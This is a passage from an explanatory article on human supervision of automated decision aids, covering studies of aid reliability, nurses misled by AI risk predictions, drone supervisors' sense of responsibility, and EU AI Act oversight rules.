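| Right 80% of the time | 89% | 80% |
| Always right | 94% | 100% |

The aid in the middle row was slightly less accurate than participants working alone, but its advice still improved their accuracy. If they had been forced to accept that advice, they would have been less accurate than with no aid. With the perfect aid, being free to ignore the advice lowered their accuracy by six percentage points. If accuracy with optional advice rises in a straight line between the two reliabilities, forcing people to accept the advice becomes better once the aid is right about 92% of the time.

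Practice may explain some of the apparent benefit of the aids, because everyone did the unaided trials first. It cannot explain why people did worse with the 80% aid than with the perfect one, since they used the 80% aid last. The researchers had also selected participants for variants of a gene that affects brain chemistry, and one of the genetic groups coped better with wrong advice and checked recommendations more often, so the averages may differ somewhat from those of an ordinary workforce.

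Rovira, McGarry and Parasuraman (2007) compared four decision aids at different levels of reliability in a similar command task. One aid only supplied information, while the other three gave increasing amounts of help with the decision. *Human Performance Consequences of Automated Decision Aids* (Manzey, Reichenbach and Onnasch, 2012) reports that all four improved performance when they were accurate. When the advice was wrong, people made less accurate decisions than they did without an aid, and accuracy fell most when the aid recommended one specific decision as the best.

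That result favours showing several possibilities over recommending one, at least when the machine can be wrong. But a list and a single recommendation also differ in how strongly they suggest an answer, so the result does not quite show that a longer list protects people. A list of four with one option highlighted might be as harmful as the single recommendation.

Other research supports restricting people to the list. *Conformal Prediction and Human Decision Making* cites an image-labelling experiment in which people were more accurate when they had to choose from the machine's prediction set. *Towards Human-AI Complementarity with Prediction Sets* (2024) describes a large study in which people could also answer from outside the set. Participants found the right answer outside the set less often than they gave a wrong answer when the set contained the right one.

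This comparison is a little unfair to the people who could go outside the set, since some of them would have picked a wrong answer from inside it. But it shows that being free to overrule a list helps little when people cannot tell that the list is wrong. In the military task, participants had a button for checking the recommendation, and the 80% aid was wrong often enough to make checking worthwhile. Strict lists should do better when they nearly always contain the right answer and people cannot easily notice the exceptions.

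### Nurses with a misleading prediction

A 2025 study in *npj Digital Medicine* by Morey, Rayo and Woods shows that people can perform badly even when they are free to ignore an automated system. According to Ohio State University's *How AI support can go wrong in safety-critical settings* (2025), 450 nursing students and 12 licensed nurses each reviewed ten patient cases and rated their concern for each patient. They always saw the patient's vital signs and laboratory results. In some conditions they also saw an AI system's percentage estimate that the patient would soon need emergency care, annotations of the relevant data, or both.

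Accurate predictions improved performance by 50 to 60%, but performance fell by more than 100% with the most misleading ones. The researchers' own article about the work, *How AI Can Degrade Human Performance in High-Stakes Settings* (AI Frontiers, 2025), reports a gain of 53 to 67% and a loss of 96 to 120%.

The loss can exceed 100% because it measures how much worse people distinguished emergencies from other cases, relative to how well they did so without AI. If nurses without AI rate their concern four points higher for emergencies than for other cases, a 100% loss means they rate both the same. A 120% loss means they rate their concern 0.8 points higher for the patients who are not emergencies.

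Such an aid could still look good on average. Suppose each prediction either improves performance by 60% or reduces it by 108%, the midpoints of the ranges AI Frontiers gives. Average performance would improve as long as more than about 64% of predictions were good, even though the nurses would do slightly worse with the bad ones than if they couldn't distinguish the patients at all. Real predictions mostly fall between these extremes, so the 64% is only an illustration, but it supports the researchers' advice to test people and machines together on cases where the machine performs well, moderately and badly, and to examine each kind separately.

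The algorithm's misleading predictions led nurses to misjudge patients whom they would have assessed correctly alone. Nurses without AI had easily handled some of the cases on which the algorithm performed poorly, so in principle nurses were well placed to correct it. The misjudgments are harmed decisions in Straitouri and colleagues' sense, even though the system removed no options.

Explanations barely helped. The annotations sometimes highlighted data that did not support the prediction, but the prediction influenced the nurses much more. The nurses did not reliably recognise when a prediction was wrong, though the researchers found no sign that they had stopped trying or had deliberately left the decision to the machine. Supervisors may therefore be unable to correct a system even when they have the right to disagree with it and the relevant data on the screen.

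People may also rely on a machine most when they are least able to check it. In *Decision-making efficiency with aided information*, participants who classified shapes were more likely to seek automated help with difficult cases, and the help influenced them more in those cases. Most requests to a remote supervisor involve cases that are difficult for the vehicle, but not necessarily for a person. For example, a reflection in a puddle can stop a vehicle, but a person can recognise it in a second.

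### Feeling responsible for a crash

Employers and regulators often want a human supervisor partly so that somebody is responsible for what the machine does. In *Don't blame me*, Faas and colleagues tested whether supervisors would feel responsible. The tenth drone flight ended in a crash whatever participants did. The researchers then asked them about their own responsibility, their part in causing the crash and what they knew about it, as well as the responsibility of the system and its developer.

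People who could select only one action felt less responsible, less causally involved and less knowledgeable than people who could choose from two, four or six. Responsibility did not differ reliably among those with two, four and six actions, so the number of options apparently did not matter once people had a choice, although the sample was too small to rule out modest differences.

The table gives rough estimates of how much of the variation in people's ranked answers was explained by the number of actions. These estimates were calculated from the reported test statistics.

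| Judgement about the crash | Sample statement | Variation explained |
|---|---|---|
| Own responsibility | "I was responsible for the crash of the drone." | 36% |
| Own causal role | "I could have prevented the drone from crashing." | 21% |
| Own knowledge | "I could have foreseen the crash of the drone." | 7% |
| System's responsibility | "The system was responsible for the crash of the drone." | 4% |

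The effect on responsibility is very large for a psychology experiment, and much larger than the effect on perceived autonomy. Blame for the developer did not reliably change. The paper's abstract reports no change in blame for the system between conditions, but its results include a significant difference between people with one action and people with six. People with one action took less responsibility, but it did not clearly shift to the developer or the system. A company that gives its supervisors only one button might have a crash that nobody feels responsible for.

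But nobody could have prevented the tenth crash, and the supervisors with one action came closest to saying so. The others accepted responsibility for an outcome that their choice had not affected, so feeling responsible is poor evidence that someone had any control. They may have assumed that one of the other buttons would have worked. They had also crashed drones through their own mistakes earlier in the session, and may have taken the last crash for another one.

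These results are hard to use as a defence of short lists. Faas and colleagues suggest that designers can remove ineffective options without reducing felt responsibility, provided they leave a meaningful choice. They also argue that it would be unreasonable to hold someone responsible if the system left only one suitable action and one unsuitable one. But people with two actions had that choice in the first nine flights, and they felt about as responsible as people with six. Perhaps the choice is meaningful only if the unsuitable action looks plausible, but then a choice would become more meaningful the better the unsuitable action was disguised.

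Few participants protested by rejecting every action. The paper gives the total once as 44 of 2,800 decisions, but its counts for the four groups add up to 50, which is still less than 2%. Since the 2,800 matches the 280 people recruited and not the 274 analysed, the 44 may leave out refusals by the six excluded people, but the paper does not explain the difference. Refusing could not save the drone, so neither total is much evidence of how often supervisors would refuse if refusing could help.

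The experiment also never tested a filter that removed the only safe action. If that caused a crash, people might reasonably feel less responsible than those in the tenth flight did, or angry with whoever designed the system.

### Is an approve-only supervisor worth having?

If a supervisor can only approve what the machine proposes, and always approves it, the outcome is the same as if the machine had acted alone, but the process is slower and costs more. The supervisor's presence can even make things worse by reassuring the public that somebody is in control. After an accident, the supervisor is also a convenient scapegoat. Elish (2019) calls this position a "moral crumple zone", after the part of a car that absorbs the force of a collision.

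Article 14 of the EU AI Act requires that people be able to oversee high-risk AI systems effectively while the systems are in use, which includes being able to disregard or reverse a system's output and to stop the system. This requirement is not yet in effect, because an amendment in force since July 2026 postponed the high-risk rules. They will apply from 2 December 2027 to systems in certain listed uses, such as recruitment, and from 2 August 2028 to those built into regulated products, as the National Law Review reported in *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026). The Act leaves most vehicles and aircraft to their own safety laws, so Article 14 will affect driverless cars and delivery drones only indirectly.

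Sterz, Baum and colleagues (2024) argue in *On the quest for effectiveness in human oversight* that complying with the AI Act takes more than giving a supervisor "approve" and "reject" buttons. As Faas and colleagues, who include Sterz, summarise the argument, effective oversight is closely tied to moral responsibility, which requires that the supervisor understand the situation, including why something is going wrong and how to prevent it, and be able to affect the outcome. Oversight built on pseudo-choices does not meet these conditions, and Sterz and colleagues say that it should not satisfy the Act.

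This argument counts against the one-action version of the drone task, in which the only sensible decision was to approve. The obvious remedy is to give the supervisor more real options, but in the experiment performance improved only when people had no meaningful choice. Faas and colleagues therefore ask whether the law should require human oversight at all where a safe design leaves the human with nothing to contribute.

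One reply is that the supervisor can contribute by refusing. A person who never proposes a manoeuvre can still stop a bad one, and doing so even occasionally may justify a salary if the alternative is a collision. In the earlier calculation, accuracy with one option equalled *r* only because the supervisor had to accept that option. A supervisor who can refuse it may stop some of the remaining errors.

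Whether letting the supervisor refuse proposals is worthwhile depends on how many good ones they also refuse. Suppose the machine is right 90% of the time, and the supervisor rejects half of its bad proposals and a tenth of its good ones. Out of 1,000 proposals, the supervisor stops 50 bad manoeuvres and blocks 90 good ones, or 1.8 good ones for each bad one stopped. If the machine is right 99% of the time, the supervisor stops five bad manoeuvres and blocks 99 good ones, or about 20 for each bad one stopped. That could still be worthwhile if a needless refusal causes a delay of a few minutes and a bad manoeuvre could kill someone, but it would be hard to justify if a bad manoeuvre would only scratch the paint.

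The calculation assumes that refusing is safe. Refusing destroyed the simulated drones, but a German driverless car that needs permission to cross a solid line has already stopped with its hazard lights on, so if the supervisor refuses, the passengers wait. The same two buttons can therefore give a supervisor either a real veto or a pseudo-choice, depending on what the machine does after a refusal.

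The supervisor must also be able to detect a bad proposal, which requires some information from outside the system that made it and enough time to use that information. The nurse study suggests that even this may not be enough if a confident prediction dominates the screen. One design worth testing would have supervisors look at the road and form a judgment before they see the vehicle's proposal.

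Supervisors who can only approve a plan may be no worse than others at noticing a mistake, but less able to take over afterwards. Manzey and colleagues had 56 engineering students supervise a simulated life-support system for a space capsule. One automated aid only diagnosed faults, another also recommended repairs, and a third carried out the repair once the student had confirmed its diagnosis and plan. Students followed wrong diagnoses with all three aids, and how much the aid did made no reliable difference. But those who had used the third aid had trouble when they had to return to manual control.

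An earlier experiment with the same kind of task gave better results for a veto. Lorenz and colleagues (2002) compared an aid that recommended actions with one that carried them out unless the operator objected in time. Operators with the veto spent more time checking the diagnosis and did better when the automation later failed completely. Manzey and colleagues caution that differences in time pressure and strong practice effects make the result hard to interpret, but it still counts against assuming that people stop paying attention as soon as the machine can act without them.

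The employer must also accept refusals. A supervisor whose bonus depends on clearing requests quickly has a reason to approve them all, which makes the veto mostly a formality. A supervisor who expects to take the blame for every accident may instead refuse anything unusual and leave passengers stuck behind parked vans.

Finally, supervisors need some experience of the machine being wrong. In the earlier life-support studies that Manzey and colleagues review, between 21% and 75% of participants acted on a false diagnosis. Most of them had not checked it properly, and people who had never seen the aid fail in training relied on it more. A control room could include false proposals in simulated sessions and record how many each supervisor catches. If supervisors catch almost none, the company would do better to improve the information on the screen, or the vehicle, than to keep paying someone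 to approve proposals.
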